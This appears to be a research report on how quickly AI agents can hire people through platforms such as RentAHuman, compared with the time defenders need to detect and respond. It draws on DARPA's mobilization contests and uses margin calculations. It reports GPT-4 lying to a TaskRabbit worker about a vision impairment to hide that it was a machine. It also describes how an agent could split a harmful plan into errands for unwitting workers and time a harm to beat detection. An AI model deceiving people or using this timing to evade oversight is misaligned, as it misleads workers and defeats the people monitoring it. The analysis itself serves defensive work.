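# How Long Hiring Humans Takes Compared with Detection and Response

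## Hiring time and response time

AI agents are programs, built on large language models, that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, such as searching, writing messages, placing orders and making payments. They have no bodies, so they need a robot or a person when a task requires someone to look at a dented car, collect a parcel or open a door. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes the person in this role as an application programming interface (API), the mechanism by which a program that lacks an ability requests work from another program.

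Nobody knows how long this dependence will last. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, and the writer Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could maintain and multiply themselves without any human labor. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. Lee grants that a decade or more before that point, an AI could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Until AI systems can do without human labor, they will have to find, pay and direct people to do much of their work in the physical world.

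Such a system might try to do something harmful because a criminal user asked for it or because the system's own goals have gone wrong. Sources differ on how much time its need to find and direct people would give anyone to intervene. The delay could be weeks or far longer. *Contra EY*, a forum post from 2022, estimates that an AI dependent on "imperfect human hands" would need thirty years or more to develop radically new technology. The delay could be only hours if, as *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) argues, marketplaces that software can operate directly have made recruiting much easier. There could also be no time at all. The forum post *the threat of ai crimes are under appreciated* argues that an AI could commit a major crime through scattered workers who do not know the plan, with no point at which a human could step in.

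### What takes time in hiring

Hiring time runs from the decision to use people until their work takes effect. It consists of recruitment, any required upfront payment, coordination, and the task itself. These steps can add up to a long time, but an employer can overlap them.

Recruitment is the part that has changed most. Mehta and Deshkumar describe the old assumption among security planners: anyone who wants accomplices must look for them on dark-web forums, over encrypted messages or through personal contacts, and all of that is slow. A marketplace does much of this work before any task exists. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the home page of a site that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The employer still has to post the job, wait for applicants and choose one. (A profile is not a person who is free this afternoon, so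 the wait does not shrink to zero.)

Employers can mostly arrange payment in advance. They can fund an account days ahead and pass a platform's or payment provider's identity check once for many jobs. Many platforms hold the employer's money in escrow until someone confirms that the task is done. Because the worker receives the money after the work, the transfer adds nothing to hiring time. Payment causes a delay only when the worker needs money first, such as for a ticket or a van.

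Instructions, too, can be written before anyone is hired, and one text can serve many workers. Some of the job posts that Mehta and Deshkumar collected offered 500 places for the same small action. Coordination becomes slow when one person's work depends on another's, which happens less often than one might think. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on criminal law, describes a hypothetical user who gets round an agent's safeguards and orders an attack. The agent splits the preparation into five errands: two purchases, the rental of storage space, a search for the location of a major sporting event, and the purchase of tickets to it. Four of these can run at the same time, and only the ticket purchase has to wait for the search. If each errand takes a day, the set takes two days instead of five.

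Each of those errands is also legal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* uses the legal term "innocent agent" for a person who does not know that someone else is using them to commit a crime. This report uses the broader term "unwitting worker" for a hired person who does not know the purpose of the task or who ordered it. Such a worker has no obvious reason to hesitate or alert anyone.

The task itself is the hardest part to shorten. A courier takes as long to cross a city whether the employer is a program or a person, and shops open at the same hours. Hiring more couriers doesn't make any of them faster, though they can work at the same time. The minimum hiring time is therefore the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. For a simple errand, that is little more than a short wait and a drive.

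### What takes time in responding

On the other side, the clock starts at the first signal: the earliest trace an outsider could have noticed, such as a job post, a message, a payment or the harm itself. Detection lag is the time from the first signal until someone able to act recognizes it as a problem. Response lag is the time from that recognition until an action takes effect, such as a closed account, a frozen payment or an arrest. The response window is the time between the first signal and the harm, in which a response could still prevent it. What remains of the window after both lags is the margin:

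**margin = (time of harm − time of first signal) − (detection lag + response lag)**

If the margin is positive, the action takes effect before the harm. If it is negative, the response comes too late for that act.

The response window can be much shorter than hiring time. An employer may spend a month on preparations that leave no visible trace, then post a job three hours before the harm. Hiring time is then a month, but defenders have only three hours to respond. If the harm is itself the first signal, the window is zero and no defender can respond in time to prevent it.

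People who guard nuclear sites have compared intrusion and response times for years. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) draws one timeline for the intruder and one for the guards, and derives a rule of "timely detection" that the response must take less time than the intruder still needs after the first detection. The International Atomic Energy Agency's handbook on protecting nuclear facilities adds that only delay after the first detection helps the response. A fence outside the range of every sensor may slow the intruder, but it gives the guards no extra time to respond. Slow recruitment in a private chat group likewise gives responders no extra time, because it happens where they can't detect it.

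Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, expresses the same idea as P > D + R, meaning that protection time must exceed detection time plus reaction time. In his example, robbers break a jewelry store's window with one blow, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes, which gives them 121 seconds to steal what they can. If the response window replaces P, the margin is the response window minus both D and R.

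The comparison with nuclear sites fails in one respect. A fence sensor is there to raise an alarm, but a job post raises none and may be public for weeks before anyone sees it as a problem. Detection lag therefore has to be measured from when an outsider could have noticed the post, not from the first alarm.

Three kinds of watcher can act. Platforms are closest to the first signal, since they hold the job post, the list of applicants and often the messages. They can take down the post, close the account or withhold the escrow. Payment providers (banks, card companies, payment apps, cryptocurrency exchanges) see who pays whom and how much, though usually not what for, and they can refuse or freeze a payment. If the worker is paid after the task, the payment that would have alerted the provider may come after the harm. Authorities (police, prosecutors and regulators) have the strongest powers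 and, unlike platforms, can stop a worker on the way to the job. But they often depend on a report from a platform, a bank, a victim or a worker, and then their detection lag includes the time it took that source to notice and report the problem.

### A three-hour errand and a six-week project

Two invented examples show how much turns on the length of the window.

At 10:00 an AI agent decides to move a parcel and immediately posts a job to collect it from a locker and leave it at an address across town. The agent's account already holds the money. By 10:40 it has chosen an applicant. By 11:00 that person has the locker code and sets off, and at 13:00 the parcel reaches the address, where it does its harm. Hiring time and the response window are both three hours, because the post was the first signal. The platform's staff recognize the post as a problem after two days and close the account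 a day later. The margin is the 3-hour response window minus the 72-hour response time, or −69 hours.

In the other example, the agent hires five people in succession on the same platform to get equipment running in a rented building. The first finds and rents the space, the second buys the equipment, the third transports it, the fourth assembles it and the fifth switches it on. The first job post appears on day 0 and the harm comes on day 42. The platform again takes two days to recognize the problem and one to act, but this time it closes the account while the first worker is still looking for a building.

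| | Three-hour errand | Six-week project |
|---|---|---|
| Response window | 3 hours | 42 days |
| Detection lag | 2 days | 2 days |
| Response lag | 1 day | 1 day |
| Margin | −69 hours | +39 days |

The 39-day margin on the right depends on someone seeing a problem in an advertisement for help with renting a storeroom. If nobody can, and only the fifth job, posted on day 35, looks wrong, then detection lag, counted from the first signal, is 37 days and the margin drops to 4 days. If the fifth job is itself a three-hour errand, posted on the last morning, the margin is −69 hours again and the six weeks gave the defenders no extra time. Aragon calls the last moment at which detection still leaves enough time the "critical detection point". With three days of lag in a 42-day project, it falls on day 39, so something recognizable has to happen before then.

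Sandia National Laboratories, the US laboratory behind Aragon's slides, lists four ways to gain time: detect the intrusion earlier, lengthen the adversary's task, assess the alarm faster, and respond faster. For the errand, relying on speed alone would be hard because the platform would have to cut its combined lag from 72 hours to under three. Lengthening the task looks easier. If the platform held every new employer's first post for three days before workers could see it, the harm would come 75 hours after the first signal, leaving a margin of three hours. This only works if someone reads the post during those three days, and honest employers would also have to wait.

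### Unused windows and later acts

The six-week project gives defenders 42 days to notice it, but if nobody looks, detection comes after the harm and the margin is still negative. Mehta and Deshkumar give an example from RentAHuman, where they applied seven screening rules to 303 job posts from February 2026. The rules flagged 52 posts, one of them wrongly. Because they wrote the rules after labeling the same posts by hand, the rules would probably make more mistakes on new posts. Still, a program can apply such rules as soon as a post arrives, and at the time of the study the platform had no such basic screening. When a case ends badly, the speed of hiring is the cause only if the defenders had no time to act, not if they had time and did not use it.

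A response that is too slow to stop the first harmful act may still stop later ones. Suppose the agent orders the three-hour errand every morning at 10:00, and the platform closes the account 72 hours after the first post. The third errand causes harm at hour 51, so its margin is −21 hours. The fourth would cause harm at hour 75, a margin of +3 hours, so the closure stops it, but three parcels have already been delivered. Whether that counts as a success depends on the harm. A defender can tolerate three fraudulent withdrawals out of a planned thousand, but one fire may be all the employer wanted. The calculation also assumes that closing the account stops the employer. If the agent opens another account under another name and nobody connects its new posts with the old ones, detection and response have to start over.

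### Why the evidence comes from human employers

Few AI systems have yet hired anyone. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected every job listing that searches of RentAHuman and a smaller rival, Human Pages, returned on May 31, 2026. Removing advertisements and other non-tasks left 779 listings. Of these, 72 had a label that named or linked an agent or bot as the employer, and they came from only 20 displayed names. The number of listings posted by AI systems may be lower still, because users or the platform assign the labels, which don't prove that an AI acted alone. A listing also doesn't show that anyone was hired. Human Pages had only one listing, and a third site, GoHireHumans, had none.

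A few AI employers are better documented. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an AI that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The job was ordinary shop work, though, and nobody was trying to stop Luna.

In the recorded cases where somebody was trying to recruit workers, almost all the employers were human, and many were criminals. These cases are still comparable to hiring by a program. Workers would find it hard to tell a program from an organizer who recruits strangers over the internet, directs them from another country and tells them as little as possible, because both are a name on a screen that sends instructions and money. Lawful employers supply the other half of the evidence, since they show how fast recruitment can go when nobody has anything to hide.

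Criminal cases reach the public record mostly because someone noticed them, so undetected schemes are missing and the known detection lags are probably shorter than the true average. An AI employer could also write to a thousand applicants in the time a human organizer needs to write to one, which would shorten recruitment and coordination but not the courier's drive across town.

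## The Red Balloon Challenge and ordinary task platforms

In 2009 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted to know how quickly people could organize over the internet to solve a nationwide problem. On October 29 it announced a $40,000 contest. On December 5, at 10:00 Eastern time, its staff put up ten red weather balloons, each eight feet across, in parks around the United States. The first team to report all ten positions would win. DARPA (2010) quotes an intelligence analyst who called the problem "impossible" by conventional methods. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* reports that the agency was ready to put the balloons up again on a second day and to accept answers for a week. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

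The MIT team heard about the contest a few days beforehand. It started with four people and opened its website on December 3. *Time-Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard et al., 2011), the team's own account, reports that it recruited almost 4,400 people in the roughly 36 hours before the balloons went up, while DARPA puts the figure at almost 5,400. The hiring time, which covers recruitment and search but not any time spent planning, was about 45 hours.

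### The payment scheme

The team promised that if it won, it would set aside $4,000 of the prize for each balloon. The first person to report a balloon's correct position would get $2,000. Whoever had invited the finder would get $1,000, whoever had invited that person would get $500, and so on up the chain, halving each time. Every recruit received a personal link to pass on, which let the team trace who had invited whom.

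Suppose Alice invites Bob, Bob invites Carol, and Carol invites Dave, who finds a balloon. Dave gets $2,000, Carol $1,000, Bob $500 and Alice $250. That comes to $3,750, and the remaining $250 goes to charity. For a chain of r people the total is:

**2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + … + 4,000/2^r = 4,000 × (1 − 1/2^r)**

Each payment is half of what remains of the $4,000 for each balloon, so the total never reaches $4,000. Even a chain of 14 people would cost only $3,999.76. The payments for all ten balloons would therefore total less than the $40,000 prize, however long the chains grew. The team owed nothing unless it won, so it did not need the money in advance.

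A simpler offer of $4,000 to each finder would have given people a reason to keep quiet, because every friend they told would be a competitor. Under the MIT scheme, a recruiter earned $1,000 if a friend they recruited found a balloon. The scheme also gave people who could not see a balloon themselves a reason to help, and about a third of the tweets spreading word of the team came from outside the United States. Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010) prove in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* that inviting all one's friends is the best choice if everyone else does the same, provided that nobody controls access to more than half of the possible recruits.

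A finder can cheat the scheme by inventing a person, "inviting" that person and reporting the balloon under the invented name. This raises the finder's take from $2,000 to $3,000 and cuts the real recruiter's share to $500. With three invented people, the finder gets $3,750. The team found no sign that anyone had succeeded, perhaps because the contest ended so quickly. The team also asked for Social Security numbers before paying.

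Pickard and colleagues measured the time between a person's sign-up and the sign-ups of those they had invited. The curve they fitted implies an average of a little over nine hours, so about four average steps fit into 36 hours. The team could do little to shorten these gaps, which depended on when people read their messages and decided to join. Excluding people who joined alone and invited nobody, each recruit brought in an average of 0.93 others, and chains tend to die out when that average is below 1.0. The total number of recruits was large because there were 845 separate chains of invitations, the biggest of which reached 602 people.

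### Preparation time and publicity

Many other teams did well, some with hardly any preparation. DARPA (2011) later reported that 19 teams found more than five balloons.

| Team | Started recruiting | People it could reach | Balloons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 2 days before | about 4,400 recruits | 10 |
| Georgia Tech | 3 weeks before | about 1,400 members | 9 |
| George Hotz, a well-known hacker | 1 hour before | 35,000 to 50,000 Twitter followers | 8 (4 by trading with other teams) |
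| Groundspeak, a geocaching company | 2 days before | several hundred thousand members | 7 |
| Spot Big Red | soon after the October announcement | few sign-ups | 1 |

DARPA concluded that the time a team had to mobilize made no significant difference to its result. Teams that had to build a network needed days, those that already had one needed less than a day, and Hotz needed less than an hour. Money and reach did not guarantee success. Spot Big Red offered rewards and had a sensible plan, but no news outlet covered the team. A team of Harvard Business School graduates claimed almost two million "impressions" but did not report a single balloon. Its leader admitted spending too much effort on marketing and too little on the search.

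DARPA and the MIT team disagree about how much publicity mattered. For most of November, DARPA's contest website drew about 1,000 visitors a day. After *The New York Times* ran a story on December 1, the average rose to 20,000. DARPA saw no decisive difference in strategy between the two leading teams and the rest, and thought that media exposure was a large part of their success. Pickard and colleagues give more of the credit to the payments. They point out that tweets about their team declined after it won, just when the press coverage was heaviest. By then nobody could earn anything by spreading the word, so the decline suggests that money mattered, but it doesn't show how far the team would have got without newspaper coverage.

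DARPA ran something close to that experiment in 2012. It offered $40,000 again, this time for finding seven posters in US cities, and announced the contest only on Twitter. Gianchandani (2012) recounts in *The DARPA Challenge That Didn’t Go Viral* that the eventual winner had three of the seven after 18 hours, but nobody had submitted all seven when the contest closed after 15 days. The lack of publicity probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because posters are harder to spot than eight-foot balloons.

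Publicity can expose an employer with something to hide. MIT's website was public from the start, so the first signal came about 45 hours before the last balloon was found. If the task had been harmful, defenders would have had nearly the whole hiring time to respond.

### False sightings

The MIT team received more than 200 reports of balloons, of which only 30 to 40 were accurate. Some people had mistaken another red balloon for one of DARPA's. Others were sabotaging their rivals, and in Royal Oak, Michigan, someone put up a decoy balloon with an impostor DARPA official beside it.

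The team had no time to build software for sorting the reports and no trusted people on the ground, so it looked for inconsistencies by hand. Several people who see the same balloon describe its position differently, for example by address, crossroads or nearby landmark, but the false reports tended to repeat one location in identical form. The team also compared the balloon's reported position with the sender's IP address, and rejected a report of a balloon in Florida that was sent from the Los Angeles area. Photographs helped because DARPA had not announced that each balloon would have a banner and an attendant, and most of the faked pictures showed neither.

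Georgia Tech's team preferred to phone the people who reported balloons. When it couldn't reach them, it called nearby businesses and asked someone to look. Some did, while others dismissed the request.

### The Tag Challenge

Unlike the balloons, the targets in the Tag Challenge, which the US State Department funded, moved around. Teams had to find and photograph five people playing jewel thieves in New York, Washington, London, Stockholm and Bratislava on March 31, 2012. The organizers released one photograph of each thief at 8:00 local time. For the next 12 hours, the five followed ordinary daily routes, each wearing a T-shirt with the contest's logo.

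The winning team, CrowdScanner, included veterans of the balloon contest and had no members in any of the five cities. Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues (2013) describe its simpler payment scheme in *Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization*: $500 for a photograph the organizers accepted, $100 for having invited the photographer, and $1 for each of the first 2,000 recruits. Finding all five people and signing up 2,000 recruits would have used exactly the $5,000 prize.

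It found three, but the reported times differ. Manuel Cebrian, a member of both winning teams, recalled in PopSci's *How To Track Down International Jewel Thieves Via Facebook* that the Bratislava photograph came after three hours and the New York one after about five. Route Fifty (2012) gives about seven hours for each. Both sources put the Washington find at around eleven hours.

Nobody found the targets in London and Stockholm, and nobody established why. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that moving targets, crowded cities and the need to recruit in three languages made the task harder than the balloon hunt. These factors don't explain very well which targets the team found. It missed the London target even though some of its members were in Southampton, an hour away. The photograph from Bratislava arrived after the team had given up on that city, where it expected few people to speak English.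 *Global Manhunt Pushes Limits of Social Mobilization* (Patringenaru and Al Zarei, 2012) reports that five days after the contest, the team was still waiting for the targets' routes so that it could compare them with its own data. Cebrian said that the team might have missed the two targets by an hour or by one recruit.

Chance may explain most of this. The team received only one genuine photograph from each of the three cities, so if any one finder had not taken part, it would have failed in that city. The Washington finder was a computer scientist who had heard about the contest through a mailing list. He noticed a large coffee mug in the target's photograph and checked a few coffee shops on his way home.

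Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013), in *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt*, are more confident. They studied tweets about the contest and estimated that, in the last days, about one in three deliberately targeted people likely to be useful, such as residents of the five cities. They conclude that such a network can in principle take less than 12 hours to find anyone who is not particularly hiding. That conclusion is too strong, because two of the five people in the contest had not been found by the deadline.

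### Workers who are already waiting

A task platform already has the workforce that both contests had to create. Online work is the extreme case. In *Crowds in Two Seconds* (2011), Bernstein and colleagues paid people a small wage to stay on call for tasks on a computer. When a request came, they could assemble a group in two seconds (the time to acceptance) and have it complete a search, such as choosing the best frame of a short video, in about ten (the time to completion). Neither figure includes the time spent recruiting these people, which the researchers had done in advance.

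Errand, courier and staffing apps apply the same idea to physical jobs, where the worker still has to travel after accepting. If a courier accepts a job after one minute and delivers an hour later, the time to acceptance is one minute, but the sender's hiring time is 61 minutes. The gap can be much longer with a staffing app, since on Monday a worker may accept a shift that starts on Friday.

Average acceptance times can also be misleadingly short, because they leave out offers that nobody accepts. Suppose an employer offers ten places, six people accept within five minutes and the other four places stay empty. The average acceptance time is at most five minutes, but the fill rate (the share of offered places that are filled) is only 60%, so the job fails if the employer needs all ten people at once.

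The balloon contest shows how long errands of this kind can take. Some teams could contact someone near a reported balloon and ask them to go and look. The Nerdfighters, fans of a video blog, had compiled more than 2,000 names with mobile numbers and addresses in less than a day, and Groundspeak could search its member database by area. DARPA found that these teams typically confirmed a balloon on the spot less than two hours after the first report. That time includes choosing a person, getting their agreement, travel and the task itself, for volunteers with no special training. It is close to the "short wait and a drive" that sets the minimum hiring time for a simple errand.

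### Willing helpers

Looking for a balloon takes no skill, carries little risk, and can be done independently of other searchers. It also sounded like fun, which DARPA thought may have mattered as much as the money. The MIT team suspected that its scheme would work only if people felt they were endorsing something good, since each recruit was in effect vouching for the project to friends. DARPA did not know whether greed alone could drive a similar chain of recruitment for a bad purpose, but expressed "hope" that such an effort would meet resistance.

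That hope offers less protection on a task platform. A courier who accepts a delivery does not have to recommend it to anyone, and a worker who does not know that a task serves a bad purpose will not refuse it for that reason. A platform that holds the payment in escrow also spares the employer much of the effort of earning workers' trust. CrowdScanner had to convince strangers that it would win and then pay them, and Rahwan and colleagues credit press coverage and early finds with making this believable. A rival's Twitter following jumped from 37 to more than 12,000 overnight, apparently because it had bought followers, but this did not seem to help.

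Chains of friends are also limited because they tend to stay among people who get along. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020) describes a simulation prompted by a later contest, FiftyNifty, which went badly. In the simulation, recruitment started with Democrats in Massachusetts and had to reach every state. The success rate fell steadily as people became less willing to join someone from the other party.

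The teams' opponents in these contests were rivals who could spread false reports but could not close a website or freeze the prize money. The authorities wanted the teams to succeed. However, a major shipping company declined a request from Georgia Tech's team to let its drivers look out for balloons along their routes, because it was worried about the drivers' safety and their attention to the job.

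## RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman lets AI agents hire people, whereas errand and courier apps assume that the customer is a person. The programmers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened it on February 1, 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) reports that Liteplo built the site in a day and a half, with AI writing much of the code. By the morning after it opened, 130 people had offered their services. A day later there were 1,000, and the day after that another 145,000.

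RentAHuman is the closest thing to a direct test of how fast software can hire people. Anyone can read the tasks and often see the number of applicants, but usually only the platform, the employer and the worker know who did the work and when.

### The TaskRabbit test of 2023

OpenAI's model GPT-4 had already got help from a paid worker in 2023, in a test by ARC Evals, a group of evaluators that later became METR. ARC Evals gave the model an account on the errand app TaskRabbit, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. It could not open the account itself because signing up required solving a CAPTCHA. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* reproduces the exchange with clock times.

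GPT-4 described the job, offered $20 and picked a worker from the app's list. The booking was for 9:30 that evening, but the worker got in touch at 7:12, asked a question at 7:13, received the answer at 7:22 and had the account ready at 7:28. The worker spent nine of those sixteen minutes waiting for GPT-4. Today's agents would probably answer faster, because in 2023 a researcher had to make every click by hand and type the result back to the model. The transcript does not show when GPT-4 began looking for a worker, so the full hiring time is unknown.

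The plan then failed at login, which required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 planned to delegate it to a copy of itself, but a researcher hinted that it should ask the worker again. The worker solved one puzzle, but the site required a second, and the worker then asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The second answer arrived at 8:14, but the puzzle had expired by the time the model returned to the login page. ARC Evals thinks the delay from having a human in the loop may explain this, though the model had also stopped to leave a five-star review and a tip.

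The worker asked the question 57 minutes after first contact. This was the only time anyone outside the test came close to recognizing that the employer was a machine, and the employer deflected the question with one lie.

### How an agent hires someone

Agents can use RentAHuman without a researcher operating the browser. They connect through an ordinary programming interface or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to outside tools. According to the platform's own instructions, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, an agent can register with a name and an email address and receive a key at once, without a human operator, or it can link its account to a person's.

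The agent then posts a task, which the site calls a bounty, with a description, a price and openings for 1 to 500 people. People apply, and the platform can notify the agent's server of each application. The agent reads the applications and accepts as many people as it needs. It can also skip the public post, search the profiles by skill and price, and hire someone directly.

For a direct hire, employers with standard accounts pay into escrow through an online checkout page, while businesses with enterprise accounts pay after the work is done. The worker sends proof, such as a photograph, and the employer approves it and releases the money. An unhappy employer can open a dispute, which freezes the escrow until an administrator decides. If the employer does nothing, the platform eventually pays the worker. In one example from the instructions, this happens two days after the deadline.

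Two of these steps can still cause delays. The checkout page may require a person with a card, and under the instructions for some bookings, the agent's human operator pays. This may not apply to every agent, since API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* (2026), a profile of the platform's software, also lists payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar and a wallet with spending limits. The other delay comes from notification emails, which the platform limits to one per worker every four hours to prevent spam. A worker who is not watching the site may therefore see an urgent follow-up message hours late.

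### Many applicants, few hires

On February 20, 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks, the oldest from February 5. Employers had posted 99 of them through the programming interface or MCP and the rest through the website. These counts don't show how many employers were AI agents, because a person can use the programming interface and a program can operate a website. But one account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, which suggests it was run by software. Workers couldn't reliably tell whether an employer was an AI agent, because the platform labeled the employer "human" in 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 posted through the programming interface or MCP.

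The median task drew 29 applications, and one drew 7,815. The paper gives the total as 50,953 applications in its text and 29,953 in a table. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the table's rows add up to it and only it fits the stated rate of 5.3 applications per hundred views.

The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places, few of which were filled. The figures for filled places also conflict. The paper's text gives 295, a fill rate of 2.4%, while the table gives 0.8%, or about 96 places. (One sentence describes the 295 as filled *tasks*, which is impossible because 168 tasks were still open and 50 had been cancelled.) The figure of 295 is the better one to use because the paper breaks it down by type of task. It is also the more cautious choice for anyone arguing that few places were filled.

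Both rates understate how well the site worked for someone who needed a single errand done, because a few social media campaigns with hundreds of places each dominate the total. Counting tasks instead of places, 39 had a worker assigned, 9 were partly filled and 37 were marked as completed, but 35 of the completed tasks showed no filled places. So about 50 tasks, or one in six, had any record of a hired worker. Some of the others were too new to have found anyone, but most were not, since 57% of all the tasks were posted on or before February 9 and had been up for at least eleven days.

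Some work also gets done without appearing in these figures. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, then followed it and sent a screenshot. The employer never accepted the application or paid, but gained a follower. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many of the "completed" tasks without workers went the same way. If so, employers got more work done than the number of filled places suggests, and a worker's action can take effect before the platform records a hire.

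The company's own count is much higher. Becher wrote on March 11 that Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500. Activity on the site may have risen quickly after February 20, or the company may count differently. On the day of the snapshot, its home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties", which is the number of *places* in the 303 tasks. The 5,500 jobs may also be places, in which case one task with 500 filled places would count as 500 jobs.

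### A reporter, a cold drink and a lobster

Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* how Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days on the site in February trying to earn money. Rogers offered his time at $20 an hour, well below the site's default of $50, and heard nothing all afternoon. He lowered the price to $5 and still heard nothing. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, and got no reply. Then he applied to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic for $110, and the agent accepted him "almost immediately".

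The delivery turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI startup, and Rogers stopped answering. The agent sent him ten messages within a day, sometimes only half an hour apart, and then wrote to his work email. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* also describes a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. Rogers took a cab to the pickup point, but his contact changed the address during the ride, and the flyers were not ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing.

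The agent recruited Rogers to deliver flowers almost immediately, but the hiring was never completed because he did not deliver them. The agent could message him again but could not make him go. He refused because he did not want to advertise a company he had never heard of, not because of danger or the law. Employers cannot easily plan for that kind of refusal.

A task in Barcelona had a much tighter schedule. An account named "Clawdia", connected through MCP, asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man at the door of a particular venue at exactly 19:30 that same day. Mehta and Deshkumar present this as a complete route from a program to a physical act, but their data contain only the post, and they do not report whether anyone turned up with the drink. The example therefore cannot show that hiring through the site takes less than a day, though it does show how little time a platform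 may have to respond. A platform that reviewed posts once a day could have missed a harmful request with the same deadline.

At least one agent did get an odd physical job done. *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, by Wilkins, describes "Lobsty Klawfman", an agent seeking someone to release a lobster into the sea. Its anonymous operators say it emailed "quite a few" of about 70 candidates before choosing a content creator in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico. On March 24 he posted a picture of a lobster in a plastic tub, rented a dinghy and let the animal go.

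The worker said the job took him two days and that he was not paid. The agent said it had released $270 from escrow. Its operators admit they stepped in several times. The agent could not watch video, so they had to tell it that the worker's footage did not show the moment of release, and it then scolded him. Checking the work was the slow and clumsy part. An employer who only wants to cause harm may not need to check the work, because the news will report the harm.

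Low completion rates also offer less protection than one might hope. If only one in three hired workers does the job, an employer who hires five people for the same errand has an 87% chance, or 1 − (2/3)^5, that at least one of them will do it. At the site's median price of $25 per worker, this costs at most $125. The calculation assumes that the workers fail for unrelated reasons. A shared problem, such as the flyers not being ready, would stop all five.

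### Seven rules that nobody had applied

To find harmful tasks, Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 posts separately and then compared their judgments. They sorted the suspicious ones into six groups:

| Kind of task | Posts |
|---|---|
| Scouting places or people, or checking facts on the ground | 12 |
| Opening accounts for someone else to use | 8 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 |
| Collecting referral bonuses by fraud | 5 |
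| Posing as someone else, for example in job interviews | 4 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 |

Workers were willing to apply for these tasks. One post asking people to create email accounts drew 87 applications, the request for help with login codes drew 79, and a post offering $150 for each verified account on a financial platform drew 35, all above the median of 29. Applying takes little effort, so some applicants might have backed out later. Still, these counts give DARPA less reason to hope that a bad purpose would meet resistance.

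The seven screening rules look for certain wording and for unusual combinations of price and number of places. By the paper's count, only one of the 52 posts they flagged was harmless. That is probably too generous, because the rules reportedly caught 51 cases of abuse but the six groups add up to only 35 posts. The paper does not explain the difference. If the other 16 were also harmless, about a third of the flags were false alarms.

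Some of the labels are also debatable. The scouting group includes seven tasks that asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The calls were part of an automated system that sent the answers to a computer, but a library's opening hours are public. The soft drink task in Barcelona has the same label.

Screening would have taken little staff time, even with many false alarms. Fifty-two flags in about two weeks is fewer than four a day. After the first week the site received 10 to 15 new posts a day, so one employee could have quickly read them all. The platform could also have hidden flagged posts from workers until someone had checked them. Without screening, requests for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as the employer wanted, and several dubious posts carried the platform's "certified" badge.

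Mehta and Deshkumar looked at the site on a single day, so they did not measure how long it took to fill a task or remove one. Their source also left out hidden and deleted tasks, so if moderators had taken down the worst posts within an hour, the sample would not include them. The surviving posts show that moderation had large gaps, but moderators may still have removed some posts.

Most of the suspicious posts involved online fraud, so the results are less informative about physical errands, where a single task may look innocent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, argues that filters will have to consider how harmless-looking tasks fit together. It also warns against generalizing about how common abuse is from the early RentAHuman data until someone has repeated the measurement on other platforms and at other times.

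### The site since February

RentAHuman gained most of its workers in the first three weeks. The later worker counts come from press reports, the platform's home page and JURIST's commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. The commentary is by an Iranian lawyer who signed up out of curiosity and thinks it is unsettled who is responsible when an agent orders a crime.

| Date in 2026 | Sign-ups or profiles, by the platform's count | Reported by |
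|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 130 | Becher |
| February 20 | 539,000 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| March 11 | more than 590,000 | Becher |
| Late March | more than 660,000 | Wilkins |
| July | more than 776,000 | JURIST |
| Early December | more than 787,000 | RentAHuman |

Growth had nearly stopped by the second half of the year. Meanwhile, the company joined the startup program Y Combinator with a team of three. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* lists newer projects such as collecting training data for robotics companies and helping to run an AI-managed laundromat. These jobs are steadier than holding up a sign for a photograph and might give the site a more reliable workforce, but the company has published no completion figures for them.

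The profiles contain little information about who these people are. Workers can buy verified status for $9.99 a month, according to Becher. API Evangelist describes more than 650,000 people on the site as verified, which is hard to believe. Two weeks after launch, Liteplo reported recurring revenue of $20,000 a month. Even if all of it came from verification fees, only about 2,000 workers were paying them, and that number would have had to grow more than three-hundredfold by July.

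Checks on employers are harder to assess because the instructions that Pkg Stats reproduces require verification for some functions, such as creating additional keys, but do not specify what an agent has to prove. The platform has at least one automatic check on workers. When the lawyer in JURIST registered from Iran, he got a notice that tasks were not available in his country. He also found that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so banks and card companies could also notice suspicious activity.

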